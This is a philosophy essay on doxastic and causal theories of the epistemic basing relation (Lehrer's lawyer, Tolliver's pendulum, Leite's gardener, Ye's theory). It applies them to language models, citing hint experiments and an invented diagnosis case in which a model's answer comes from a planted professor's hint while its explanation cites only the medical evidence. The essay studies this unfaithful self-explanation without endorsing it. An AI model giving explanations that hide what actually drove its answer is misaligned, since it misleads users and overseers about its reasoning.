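# Must a reasoner believe that its reasons support its beliefs? Doxastic theories of the basing relation and language models

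## Believing for a reason, and what a model's answer has to do with it

People often have more reasons for a belief than they use. Someone may have read a sound forecast of rain and yet expect rain only because her knee aches. The epistemic basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which a person actually holds it, a definition close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Below, R is the reason and P is the proposition the person believes.

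Philosophers disagree about what links a reason R to a belief that P. On causal theories, R must produce or sustain the belief. Doxastic theories (from the Greek for belief) appeal instead to a further belief that R supports P. Hybrid theories use both. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, add a new kind of case to this dispute. A model can give a good reason for its answer, and a reader may still wonder whether that reason had anything to do with the answer.

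### Having a reason and believing for it

In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors at the trial of a Mr. Mansour. Both follow the trial closely, so both have good reason to believe that he is guilty, and he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows that Mansour is guilty, even though both jurors have the same evidence. Miss Not would presumably still have believed he was guilty if the evidence had pointed to somebody else.

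Epistemologists describe the difference with two terms that go back to Roderick Firth in 1978. Propositional justification is having good enough reason to believe P, and one can have it without believing P. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, give the example of someone who knows that Simon said he would be home and that Simon is reliable, but never forms the belief that Simon is home. Doxastic justification is believing P in a justified way. On the common account they set out, it requires sufficient reasons for P, the belief that P, and an appropriate connection between the two. Most epistemologists take the connection to be basing. Miss Not has the reasons and the belief but lacks the connection.

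Turri tells the story to attack the simple view it suggests, that a belief based on good reasons is justified. Another of his jurors, Miss Improper, reasons from Mansour's motive, his earlier threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints on the weapon. She accepts that these make his guilt overwhelmingly likely because she read it in tea leaves. Her belief is based on excellent reasons but is still not justified. Mr. F.A. Lacy knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons and that they will play them. He concludes that the Spurs will win, but by a rule that would have let him conclude anything. His belief is not justified either, even though Turri adds that Lacy's premises cause it and that Lacy believes they are an impeccable reason for it. So an account of basing identifies the reasons a belief rests on but leaves open whether the believer has used them well. Similarly, the right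 evidence could produce a model's answer through a bad process.

Turri observes in *Believing For a Reason* that reasons make a difference: if we learn that eyewitness testimony had no effect on what a juror believes, we conclude that it was not her reason. Yet the simple causal view, on which R is someone's reason for a belief just when R causes it, seems to require too little. In Alvin Plantinga's much-repeated example, I suddenly see Sylvia and form the belief that I see her. This startles me so that I drop my tea and scald my leg, and I come to believe that my leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia is part of what caused that belief, but it is not my reason for it. Requiring a direct mental cause does not solve the problem. In an example of Turri's, a random malfunction in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this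 season. The belief about the lettuce explains why Wilt expects the wins, as a brain lesion might, but it is not *his* reason for expecting them. *Epistemic Reasons II* also distinguishes a reason why someone believes something from the believer's own reason for it.

Causal theorists answer that the cause has to work in the right way, and they have made several attempts to say what that way is. Doxastic theorists instead point out that in both stories the person doesn't believe that the reason supports the conclusion. Wilt, for example, does not think that limp lettuce is a sign of a good football season.

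### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

That missing thought needs careful handling, because two others resemble it. Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, has a conversation that brings it out. A man says that his lawn has moles. Asked why he believes this, he mentions the holes, the hillocks and the collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good reasons for thinking that a lawn has moles, he replies that he has no idea and no views on the matter. Leite finds the reply so bizarre that he cannot fully imagine a competent adult giving it seriously, and he takes this as some evidence that offering a reason commits a person to its being a good one. In a less peculiar gardener, there are three beliefs to keep apart:

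- The holes and tunnels are a sign of moles. This is the *supporting belief*, that R supports P.
- My belief that there are holes and tunnels supports my belief that there are moles. This is a *second-order belief*, a belief about one's own beliefs.
- I believe that there are moles because of the holes and tunnels. This is the *explanatory belief*.

The supporting belief is about lawns, not the gardener. He could hold it about a neighbour's garden, or while having no opinion on whether there are moles in his own. Leite says more broadly that beliefs that one thing is evidence for another are generally not higher-order, since they need not refer to anyone's states of belief. The other two beliefs on the list are about the gardener. The literature blurs this difference a little by calling the belief that doxastic theories require a "meta-belief", which sounds like a belief about beliefs. Sometimes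 it is one, as in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against these theories, where a cult member called Ezekiel comes to think that his belief in God is a good reason to believe everything else he believes. But a theory that requires only the supporting belief does not require self-knowledge, and this makes a large difference to what a language model would need to satisfy it.

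The supporting belief can also be true while the explanatory belief is false. Miss Not may correctly believe that the fingerprints point to Mansour but be mistaken when she says that they convinced her. Silva and Oliveira recount a sceptical argument that Jonathan Schaffer built on this possibility. In it, a "debasing demon" makes people believe things on a blind guess and leaves them with the false impression that they relied on the evidence, though they are right about what the evidence supports.

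A self-report, meaning a statement of why one gave an answer, states the explanatory belief. "I said moles because of the tunnels" is a claim about what led the speaker to say it. An ordinary "why do you think so?" is less clear, since people often answer by just mentioning the tunnels. Gilbert Harman held that to wonder whether a consideration is one of your reasons is to wonder whether it influenced your conclusion, which makes the answer a report about the speaker's psychology. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, objects that people don't answer this way. They consider what supports the conclusion that there are moles, and their listeners treat the reply as a commitment, which they can challenge by asking whether the speaker is really willing to rest the belief on that reason. If Leite is right, the gardener's "because of the tunnels" also conveys the supporting belief.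 The two beliefs still have different truth conditions, since the truth of the supporting belief depends on facts about moles, while that of the explanatory belief depends only on facts about the gardener.

### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A surrounding program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) stresses that every application, whether it answers questions, solves puzzles or writes screenplays, relies on the same core operation of generating likely continuations of word sequences.

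A model calculates the probabilities from the text in a long series of steps, which involve two sorts of numbers. The weights come from training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular text, so they differ from one prompt to the next. If anything inside a model amounts to registering that *this* patient has a rash, it has to be a pattern in the activations. A general lesson such as "new drugs sometimes cause rashes" would have to come from the weights, and could affect an answer only through the activations they help to produce.

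Many models work through a question in text called a chain of thought. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, the model is given an input, generates the chain of thought, and then makes its prediction. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain can help shape the answer. But it doesn't have to, since the question alone may already have made one answer nearly certain.

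A user can also ask for an explanation afterwards. This explanation played no part in producing the answer, because it came later. To write it, the model continues a text that contains the question, its own answer and the request for reasons. The activations from the earlier text are still available (or the program computes them afresh), so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the answer, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does. If the answer was a diagnosis, for example, a sound medical argument for it is a likely continuation of the request, however the model arrived at the diagnosis.

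People are often in a similar position. Bondy and Carter report in *Well-Founded Belief* that, according to current orthodoxy, being justified is entirely distinct from being able to give a justification. They borrow Keith Korcz's case of someone who holds a belief on bad grounds, is pressed to defend it, and discovers that she had good grounds all along. She may believe it on the good grounds from then on, but that does not make them the grounds on which she believed it before anyone asked.

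To discuss a model's reasons, we have to assume that its answer can express something enough like a belief for the question of basing to arise. This assumption is open to dispute. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a simple argument for it: models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something means believing it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers the related idea that models have degrees of confidence, and finds it plausible but the current evidence inconclusive.

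Few authors have applied theories of basing to language models. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's related idea that to infer something, one must take one's premises to support it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses the term "basing" itself. He had models choose settings for a compiler (the program that turns code into something a machine can run) and for the training of other models. In the compiler task, the rate of successful choices was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations; in the training task, it was 30 points lower. Two tasks are a small sample, and he leaves open whether the pattern extends beyond them. He concludes that a system deserves credit for understanding only if, among other things, a proper basing relation links its explanations to its actions. This link differs from the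 one between a belief and its reason, so his results, which show that good explanations and good choices can occur separately, bear on doxastic theories only indirectly.

### The rash and the professor

The following invented case will come up again. A model receives a patient's history and a list of possible diagnoses, of which answer B is a drug reaction. According to the history, the patient developed a rash after starting a new drug. The prompt also contains a remark, referred to here as the hint, that a professor favours answer B. The model answers B and cites the rash after the new drug, but does not mention the professor.

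Real experiments have used similar hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) added the sentence "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched their answer to D, and did not always describe the sentence's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses nearly the same wording for a hint towards an option the model did not choose without it, which makes a change of answer easy to spot. In the invented case, we don't have the model's answer without the hint to compare.

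Here R is that the rash followed the new drug, and P is that the patient has a drug reaction. The supporting belief would be the medical claim that a rash of this kind is evidence of a drug reaction. If the model's explanation expresses a belief at all, it is the explanatory belief that the model answered B because of the rash.

The model may have answered B because of the rash, the hint, or both. If both contributed, each may have been enough alone, or the two may have been needed together. Deleting the hint and running the model again would only partly settle which of these happened. If the answer is still B, the rash was enough without the hint, but the hint may have been enough as well. If the answer changes, the hint made a difference, but the rash may still have been needed alongside it.

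A professor's opinion is also evidence of a sort, so an answer that came entirely from the hint could still be given for a reason, though not the one in the explanation. The rash would then be a good reason that was available but unused, roughly like the trial evidence in Miss Not's case.

Suppose this is what happened, and that the model also registered the rash and believed that the rash supported its answer. A causal theorist will deny that the answer is based on the rash, even if the explanation is medically sound. The simplest version of the doxastic theory implies that the answer is based on it.

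## Theories on which the supporting belief is enough

Leite's gardener is evidence that nobody believes P for reason R without also believing that R supports P. If the gardener has no view on whether tunnels are a sign of moles, it is hard to accept the tunnels as his reason for believing in the moles. But his story doesn't show the stronger claim that this supporting belief is sufficient. If it were, a gardener who had it would believe in the moles because of the tunnels, whatever had actually convinced him.

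A counterexample to the necessity claim would be someone who believes P for reason R without thinking that R supports P, as small children perhaps do. A counterexample to the sufficiency claim would be someone who believes R, believes P and thinks that R supports P, but doesn't believe P for reason R.

Philosophers have used "doxastic theory" for both claims. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) applies it to any theory that makes the supporting belief necessary. Its main example is Robert Audi's theory, which also requires R to help explain why the person believes P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to theories that make the supporting belief sufficient. Sufficiency is the bolder claim because, if it is true, we could find out what someone's reasons are without finding out what produced her belief. Few philosophers hold it without adding something to it.

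### The lawyer and the cards

Keith Lehrer supplied the main motive for the bolder claim with a 1971 example. A lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, comes to believe from a reading that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated argument that proves the same thing, and sees that it does. But he shares the general wish to have found the killer of all eight victims, and only the cards can overcome that wish; the argument alone could not. Lehrer nevertheless thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. If that is right, and if knowledge requires a belief based on a good reason, then the lawyer's belief is based on an argument that did not cause it. The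 lawyer's recognition that the argument proves his client innocent is the obvious candidate for the link between them.

Many philosophers deny that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman found it intuitively wrong to credit him with knowledge, or even a justified belief, if the cards alone determined what he believed. Audi argued for the same verdict, as Korcz explains. If the cards had come out differently, the lawyer would have believed that his client was guilty. He would have believed the client was innocent even if the client had been guilty. He would also have believed other falsehoods if the cards had pointed to them, such as that the client's spouse was the murderer. Audi thinks that when someone's belief is justified, it should not be a matter of good luck that he doesn't believe something false instead.

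Korcz replies that these points depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it, luck is no longer involved, and the argument can still add to his justification. But this change weakens Lehrer's case in another way. The cards now give the lawyer a good reason without the argument, so his being justified doesn't show that his belief is based on the argument. Korcz also says that the lawyer's sincere recognition of the argument's force indicates that his belief is based on it, as long as he isn't rationalising. Someone who already leans towards a doxastic theory will agree, but Korcz gives causal theorists no reason to accept this.

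Korcz uses a companion case for a different purpose. Another lawyer has the same cards and the same argument, which depends on the claim that the client could not have got the eighth murder weapon. She concludes from the cards that he is innocent purely because of his character, so she dismisses the argument and supposes that he got the weapon somehow. Korcz judges that her belief is not based on the argument, and this seems right. The argument causes neither lawyer's belief, so if Lehrer's lawyer does believe for that reason, his supporting belief is the natural explanation of the difference. But anyone who sides with Goldman will say that neither lawyer believes for that reason, which leaves no difference to explain.

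### Tolliver's definition and the pendulum

Joseph Tolliver accepted Lehrer's verdict and in 1982 proposed a definition to fit it. He was responding to Marshall Swain, who had tried to explain the lawyer's case while keeping a link between reasons and causes. For Swain, R can be a reason for which someone believes P if R *would* have caused the belief had the belief's actual causes been absent while R and the belief remained. If the cards were absent but the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence, the wish that blocked the argument would have to be absent too, so the argument would have produced the belief.

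Tolliver's objection concerns a physics student who knows that a pendulum's length and its period (the time of one complete swing) each determine the other. She measures the length and calculates the period, so her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But suppose she had held both beliefs without taking the measurement. Tolliver claims that her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length, so Swain's theory wrongly implies that her belief about the length is also based on her belief about the period. Swain's defenders could answer that the student would first have to reason further, and that the theory should not allow for such changes.

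Tolliver's own definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, has three conditions. With R and P as the letters, a person bases her belief that P on R at a time t if and only if:

1. at t she believes P and believes R;
2. at t she believes that the truth of R is evidence for the truth of P;
3. where h is her estimate at t of the likelihood of P (above 0 and at most 1), if she came to believe R for the first time at t, she would give a higher estimate at t than before t to the proposition that *the likelihood of P is at least h*.

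Tolliver's last condition is that learning R has to make the person more confident that P is at least as likely as she now takes it to be. This confidence is separate from her estimate of how likely P is. She might put the chance of rain at 70 per cent and still wonder whether the evidence makes rain that likely.

Suppose the student measures the pendulum's length as 1.00 metre. For small swings, the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.81 metres per second squared. This gives a period of about 2.01 seconds. She might have misread the ruler, so she is 95 per cent confident of the length. She trusts the formula completely, so she is also 95 per cent confident of the period.

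Let R be the length and P the period, so that h is 0.95. Before she learned the length, she would have given, say, a 5 per cent chance that a period of 2.01 seconds had a likelihood of at least 0.95. Once she has the measurement, she raises this to 80 per cent, because she is fairly sure she judged the ruler's accuracy correctly. Her estimate has risen, so her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length.

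If we swap them, R is the period and P is the length. She has already measured the length and is 80 per cent sure that its likelihood is at least 0.95. Then she calculates the period and believes it for the first time. Because she used the length to calculate the period, the result gives her no new information about the length, and her estimate stays at 80 per cent. The third condition fails, so her belief about the length is not based on her belief about the period. We could not have concluded this from the first two conditions, since she believes both propositions and takes each to be evidence for the other.

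This is the right answer, but it depends on how she comes to believe the period. Tolliver's condition has us suppose that she comes to believe R for the first time, but it doesn't specify how. If she had timed the pendulum with a stopwatch, a reading of 2.01 seconds would have confirmed her use of the ruler and raised her estimate for the length. To get the right answer, we have to suppose that she would learn the period as she actually did, by calculating it from the length. But a causal theorist would explain the direction of basing by citing just this fact, that her belief about the period came from her belief about the length. A defender of Tolliver could reply that what matters is the student's knowledge that a figure calculated from the length can't be a check on the length. This reply works as long as she remembers where the figure came from.

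The definition also implies, awkwardly, that if a student does use both instruments, each of her beliefs is based on the other, because each result makes her surer of the other. This may be harmless, since each belief is also based on its own measurement.

A more serious difficulty concerns the lawyer, whose case was Tolliver's reason for wanting a doxastic theory. The lawyer has absolute faith in the cards. If he is already certain that his client is innocent, and certain that this certainty is warranted, then finding the argument can't raise his estimates. By the third condition, his belief is therefore not based on the argument. Tolliver can keep Lehrer's verdict only if the lawyer has some doubt left for the argument to remove. He might, for instance, be 99 per cent sure that his client is innocent but only 90 per cent sure that the likelihood is really that high.

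### Setiya's simpler account and the driver's licence

Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, defends a simpler view. To believe P for the reason that R is just to believe P and to believe that the fact that R is evidence that P. His motive comes from a dispute about whether we are active in our beliefs in a way that goes beyond having and changing them. Believing for reasons looks like a good example of such activity. Setiya accepts that we believe things for reasons but denies that this involves any further activity. In a passage quoted in *Husserl on Epistemic Agency*, he says that believing on a certain ground is a static condition and that the only mistake would be "to miss its static character". A combination of two beliefs fits this description well, because having both beliefs doesn't require anything to happen.

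Setiya's account is close to Tolliver's without the third condition, so it can't determine which belief is based on which. The pendulum student believes that the length is evidence of the period and that the period is evidence of the length, so on Setiya's account she holds each belief on the basis of the other. He could accept this and say that a complete list of her grounds includes both. But when she is asked why she thinks the pendulum is a metre long, she will mention the ruler, and it would be odd for her to mention the period, which she worked out from the ruler's reading.

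Leite gives an everyday counterexample in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*. He believes that he lives in the United States and that his driver's licence shows an address there, and he takes the address on the licence to be evidence that he lives there. But it isn't his reason for believing that he does. Most people could give dozens of similar examples about where they live or what their names are. If the supporting belief were enough, every fact that we recognised as evidence for something we already believed would immediately become one of our reasons for believing it.

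Tolliver's definition handles this case better. Leite is presumably as certain as possible of where he lives, so learning what is on his licence would not raise his estimate. The third condition therefore fails, and on this definition his belief is not based on the licence. But the definition excludes the fully certain lawyer for the same reason. It separates the two cases only if we make the lawyer less certain than Lehrer did.

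Setiya's account also leaves unexplained why "the gardener believes there are moles *because of* the tunnels" sounds like an explanation of his belief. Two beliefs that he merely holds at the same time don't explain each other. A defender has to say that "because" in this sentence introduces the gardener's evidence and does not explain his state of mind.

### Making something one's reason by appealing to it

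The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* as an example of a doxastic theory, but as the licence example shows, Leite doesn't think the supporting belief is enough by itself. He thinks that, cases of irrationality aside, a person makes R a reason for which she believes P when she explicitly infers P from R or sincerely defends her belief by appealing to R. The person in the licence example could make the licence his reason in this way, but so far he has had no occasion to.

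In *On Justifying and Being Justified*, Leite compares this to sincerely saying "I intend to". The sincere statement is enough for the speaker to have the intention, unless her rationality has gone badly wrong. But people can't intend whatever they like. Leite can't sincerely declare that he intends to jump out of his third-floor office window, and he doesn't think that people can choose their reasons at will either.

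Leite argues against the view that a person's reasons are already settled before she states them, so that her statement is a report that may be mistaken. He thinks this view would make it too easy to escape criticism. Suppose someone defends a belief and her listener refutes every reason she gives. If she had only been offering a hypothesis about her own mind, she could reply that perhaps those weren't her real reasons, and that her belief may still be justified. We wouldn't normally accept this reply. We would expect her to find better reasons or give up the belief.

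A causal theorist might answer that a person's deliberations usually affect what sustains her beliefs, and that this is enough to make her answerable for them. Leite replies with the example of a hypnotist who has perfect control over what his victims believe. The hypnotist is responsible for their having those beliefs, but the beliefs aren't his. Likewise, Leite argues, reliable control over what sustains a belief doesn't make the considerations that sustain it one's own reasons.

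His argument gives good reason to think that stating a reason creates an obligation, but it is less clear that the argument settles what the belief rests on. Someone who gives a bad argument in public owes her listeners a retraction even if the argument had nothing to do with why she believed its conclusion. A causal theorist can accept this obligation and explain it by what the speaker did in the conversation.

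Leite's full account of basing has two conditions. First, the person believes R, endorses it as an adequate reason for P, and is committed to responding appropriately if it turns out not to be one. Second, these endorsements and commitments must play a suitable part in an ordinary psychological explanation of her belief, thinking and conduct. She need not have stated her reason. For example, if two people are crossing a snowy meadow and one remarks that somebody has been there recently, the other can see the footprints ahead and work out the reason. Forming the belief in these circumstances already commits the speaker to giving it up, or finding another reason, if the marks turn out not to be footprints.

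Because of the requirement about explanation, Leite holds only a qualified version of the sufficiency claim. He thinks a sincere appeal to R is enough in a rational person, because a rational person's commitments explain what she believes. Whether anything a language model writes could be a sincere appeal in this sense is a separate question, discussed under "Could a model's explanation supply the supporting belief?".

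### Ezekiel and the bus

Ezekiel, a cult member in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believes whatever his leader Exidor tells him. When Exidor says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason to believe everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this. Suppose that he also expects a bus at ten past eight because he has read the timetable. If the supporting belief is enough, his belief in God is now also a basis for expecting the bus, and for believing that he has two hands and that Exidor is trustworthy. Exidor's remark would give all of Ezekiel's other beliefs a new basis without changing how he holds any of them.

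A defender could accept this and say that Ezekiel has foolish reasons because he has a foolish view about what supports what. But if he lost his faith that afternoon, he would probably still go to the bus stop at eight, which fits badly with this reply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a plausible doxastic theory would require a person to be directly aware of the reason. But Ezekiel is well aware of his belief in God. He just has no idea how it bears on buses. To exclude him, the theory would have to require awareness of the *support*, which seems too strict. A patient may accept on her doctor's word that a certain blood result indicates anaemia, without any idea why, and then conclude from her own result that she is anaemic. Her supporting belief comes from an authority, just as Ezekiel's does. One obvious difference is that the blood result led her to her conclusion, whereas Ezekiel's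 faith did not lead him to expect the bus.

Tolliver's third condition draws a sensible line, but it excludes Ezekiel only if his supporting belief makes no difference to his estimates. If he takes Exidor's remark seriously enough, coming to believe in God for the first time would make him more confident about the bus, and his expectation is therefore based on his faith. If he assents to the remark but it doesn't affect his other opinions, his estimate won't change and there is no basing relation.

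On Leite's account, Ezekiel must be committed to reconsidering his belief about the bus if his faith turns out to be a bad reason, and this commitment must show in his thinking and conduct. He goes to the bus stop without a second thought after losing his faith, which suggests that he has no such commitment. Korcz later proposed a different remedy, which restricts how the supporting belief may arise and belongs with his own theory.

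### A good reason that does nothing

The same problem arises in cases of rationalisation, where the supporting belief is true and the person is sincere, but the reason makes no difference to what she believes. So the problem isn't due to the absurdity of Ezekiel's supporting belief.

Miss Not is the juror who thought Mansour guilty because he looked suspicious. Suppose she also understands that the fingerprints on the weapon point to him. Then she believes R, believes P, and correctly believes that R supports P. On Setiya's account, her belief that he is guilty is therefore based on the fingerprints, just as Miss Knowit's is. But the jurors were meant to illustrate the difference between having good reasons and believing for them. If the supporting belief is enough, this difference disappears for anyone who recognises good evidence, and Miss Not's belief can become properly based without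 her becoming any more responsive to the evidence.

Defenders can try to exclude rationalisers. Audi had accused Lehrer's lawyer of rationalising, and Korcz replies that the lawyer need not be, since he may have no doubts about the complicated argument and no dissatisfaction with his original reasons. But Miss Not can also be content with her impression of Mansour's face and have no doubts about the fingerprints, so this description of a rationaliser doesn't apply to her. If a person instead counts as rationalising whenever the reason she cites doesn't explain her belief, then Miss Not is a rationaliser, but so is the lawyer. The theory would then keep its intuitive verdict on Miss Not but lose the lawyer's case, which motivated the theory.

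Another defence separates what explains a belief from the believer's evidence for it. According to a note in Leite's earlier paper, Lehrer held that the reasons on which a belief is based are those in the correct answer to "How do you know that P?", even if the believer couldn't give this answer herself. On this view, Miss Not's reaction to Mansour's face explains her belief, and the fingerprints are her evidence for it. This makes the lawyer's case easier to understand. But it assumes that there is a correct answer to how Miss Not knows, and the usual judgement is that she doesn't know.

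Tolliver can be more specific. If Miss Not made up her mind when she saw Mansour, and learning about the fingerprints wouldn't have changed her estimates, then the third condition fails and her belief is not based on the fingerprints. If they would have made her more confident, they count as a basis under Tolliver's definition, even if she would have voted to convict without them. It may be right to give her some credit for this, since the evidence would at least have affected how sure she was.

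On Leite's account, the reasons a person offers for a belief are not his reasons if they do not explain why he believes as he does, even if he offers them sincerely and relies on them when deliberating in private. This is the ordinary verdict on the rationaliser, and it follows from the explanatory part of the account. In practice, however, a sincere rationaliser and a rational person can say exactly the same things, so we would have to find out what explains the belief to tell them apart. The account therefore loses its supposed advantage of not requiring us to look into this.

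### The rash as a reason the model did not use

Tolliver, Leite and Setiya were writing about people, so applying their accounts to a language model means extending those accounts. In the earlier case of the patient with the rash, suppose that the professor's hint alone caused the model to answer B, a drug reaction. Suppose also that the model believes the patient has a drug reaction, has registered that the rash followed the new drug, and believes that this supports the diagnosis.

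On Setiya's account, the supporting belief is enough, so the answer is based on the rash even though the model would have given the same answer without it. More strangely, if the model doesn't believe that a professor's opinion is evidence for a diagnosis, its answer is not based on the hint, even though the hint alone produced it. The model could then leave the professor out of its explanation and still give a complete list of its reasons.

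Leite's account implies the opposite. Even if we could treat the model's explanation as a sincere appeal to the rash, the rash did not explain the answer when the model gave it, so the model is in the same position as the rationaliser.

On Tolliver's definition, the result also depends on what would happen if the model came to believe R for the first time, which an experimenter could at least approximate. Suppose the model puts the likelihood of a drug reaction at 85 per cent. Within a single conversation, it can't easily go back to a state in which it hasn't read about the rash, because the earlier text remains part of what it is processing. The experimenter can instead start fresh sessions, some with the sentence about the rash and some without it, and keep everything else the same, including the hint. If the estimate is higher in the sessions that mention the rash, the third condition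 is roughly satisfied. The model might answer B in every session because of the hint, and the answer would still count as based on the rash, provided the first two conditions also hold. If the hint had made the model completely certain, the rash couldn't raise its estimate, as with the lawyer whose faith was absolute.

This is only an approximation, since Tolliver had in mind one person before and after learning something, and the experimenter compares separate runs of a model. It also matters which estimate she asks for. The probability the model assigns to the token "B" is the probability that it will write "B", and the hint may raise that directly. She would come closer by asking how likely a drug reaction is, but Tolliver's condition requires an estimate of the probability that this likelihood is at least 85 per cent. Many people would struggle to give such an estimate, and a model's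 answer could be just a plausible-looking number.

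## Theories that require both a cause and a supporting belief

A supporting belief can be idle, as Miss Not's belief about the fingerprints is. Turri gives a similar case. Martin judges that there are two good pieces of evidence for life beyond Earth: the water beneath the surface of Mars and the abundance of the conditions for life throughout the universe. But he is exhausted after months on the academic job market, and he believes in life elsewhere only because the conditions for it are so abundant.

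The causal theorist can say that a causal link between the water and his belief is missing. Blake-Turner sets out a general argument of this kind in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*. People usually have several good reasons for what they do or believe, and it is hard to say which ones they acted or believed on without mentioning causes.

A cause isn't enough either, as shown by the case of Wilt, in which a brain malfunction led him from limp lettuce to a football prediction. *Conjunctive* theories therefore require both a causal link and a supporting belief. They imply that Martin's belief is not based on the water and that Wilt's is not based on the lettuce. They also imply, as Goldman holds, that the belief of Lehrer's lawyer is not based on the complicated argument, because the argument didn't cause it.

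### Audi's guidance and Moser's awareness

Helen Longino's 1978 paper on inference may be an early example. Korcz writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she makes the supporting belief necessary but not sufficient, though he had earlier listed her among those who suggest that it is sufficient.

Robert Audi's 1986 theory is clearer on this point and much more detailed. It covers beliefs based on other beliefs, since Audi thinks that a perceptual experience can be the basis of a belief without any supporting belief. In his account, as Korcz quotes it, a person believes P for reason R if and only if:

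1. she believes P and believes R;
2. she believes that some relation of support holds between R and P, for example that R implies, confirms or explains P;
3. her belief that R and her belief about support together fully explain why she believes P;
4. she is disposed to attribute her belief that P to those two beliefs, without having to infer this or search for reasons;
5. those beliefs do not produce or sustain her belief that P by accident;
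6. they do not do so through an "alien intermediary".

Audi requires a supporting belief as well as a cause because he thinks a reason *guides* a belief and doesn't merely cause it. Someone who hears her brakes squeak will tend to conclude that they are worn, but not that she is being a nuisance, unless she also thinks that squeaky brakes make a driver a nuisance. Her beliefs about what supports what explain why she draws one conclusion and not the other. Korcz replies that perceptual experiences also produce some beliefs and not others, and by Audi's own account they can do this without a supporting belief. He suggests that many beliefs acting together, including background beliefs about brakes, could be just as selective.

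Korcz also offers a counterexample. A man caught up in a television commercial comes to think that Pepsi is good because the advertisements are so clever. If he ever considered whether clever advertisements are a sign of good soda, he would find the idea ridiculous and stop relying on them. Until then, he will talk excitedly about the advertisements when asked why he thinks Pepsi is good. Audi could answer that the man is only reporting what excited him. This answer is fairly plausible, since the man would stop relying on the advertisements as soon as he considered whether they bear on the soda's quality.

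The fourth condition is harder to defend. It requires a readiness to form something like the explanatory belief, that one believes P because of R, but people can have R as their reason and be wrong about this. Korcz's example is Wiley, who has studied so many pictures of roadrunners that his mind is full of them. He sees a blur cross a desert road and, knowing what small blurs in that desert usually are, concludes that it was a roadrunner. He thinks he saw the bird clearly, so he would never mention his background knowledge as a reason, though it seems to be part of his reason.

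Paul Moser's 1989 theory requires less. A belief that P is based on a justifying reason R if believing R and "associating" R with P together sustain the belief in a nondeviant way. To associate R with P, a person must at some time have been directly aware of R's supporting P and, as a nondeviant result of that awareness, be disposed to focus on R if she attends only to her evidence for P. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this direct awareness to being aware of one's thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty". So Moser doesn't require the person to have a concept of evidence or to put the support into words.

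Direct awareness does restrict the theory in another way, because nobody can be aware of R's supporting P if R doesn't support P, though they can falsely believe that it does. This restriction suits Moser, who was defining basing only for reasons that justify, but it excludes beliefs held for bad reasons. Korcz objects that the awareness condition is too strong even for good reasons. He might learn from an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots and realise only later that his belief had also rested on the textbook's reliability all along.

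Neither theory explains which causal routes from R to P count. Moser uses "nondeviant" twice in his definitions. Audi gives examples of alien intermediaries but, according to Korcz, no analysis of them.

### Ye's theory and the computer mouse

Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, thinks that attempts to solve this problem have looked in the wrong place. They examine *how* R leads to the belief, for instance whether the route is direct or stays within the person's mind. But suppose that someone believes it is cold, wet and windy, concludes that it is cold and wet, and from this concludes that it is cold. The last belief is based on the first even though the route between them is indirect and may include purely physical events in her brain. Ye proposes to look instead at *why* R leads to the belief. On her theory, a belief that P is based on R just in case:

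- R causes the belief; and
- the person's believing that R supports P causes R to have this effect.

For example, someone might conclude that she is mortal from the fact that all humans are mortal. That fact leads her to the conclusion because she thinks it supports the conclusion. If a glitch in her brain led her from one to the other without her seeing any connection between them, the fact would not be her reason.

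Ye uses a distinction from Fred Dretske to explain how a belief can cause one thing to cause another. When someone presses a button on a computer mouse and the cursor moves, the press is the *triggering* cause of the movement. The engineers who built the computer are a *structuring* cause, because they made it so that pressing the button moves the cursor. In the same way, R triggers the belief that P, and the supporting belief sets the person up so that R can do this. The gardener's discovery of tunnels triggers his belief that there are moles, and his belief that tunnels are a sign of moles explains why the discovery has that result.

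The supporting belief can form after the causal chain has begun. Someone may infer B from A, then C from B, and see only at the second step that A supports C. Ye requires the supporting belief to be in place before the causal chain is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that R presumably doesn't have to produce the belief based on it, since R could sustain a belief the person already has. Miss Not could then believe Mansour is guilty because of his face, and much later come to believe it because of the fingerprints.

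### Joe, the pessimist and the hot room

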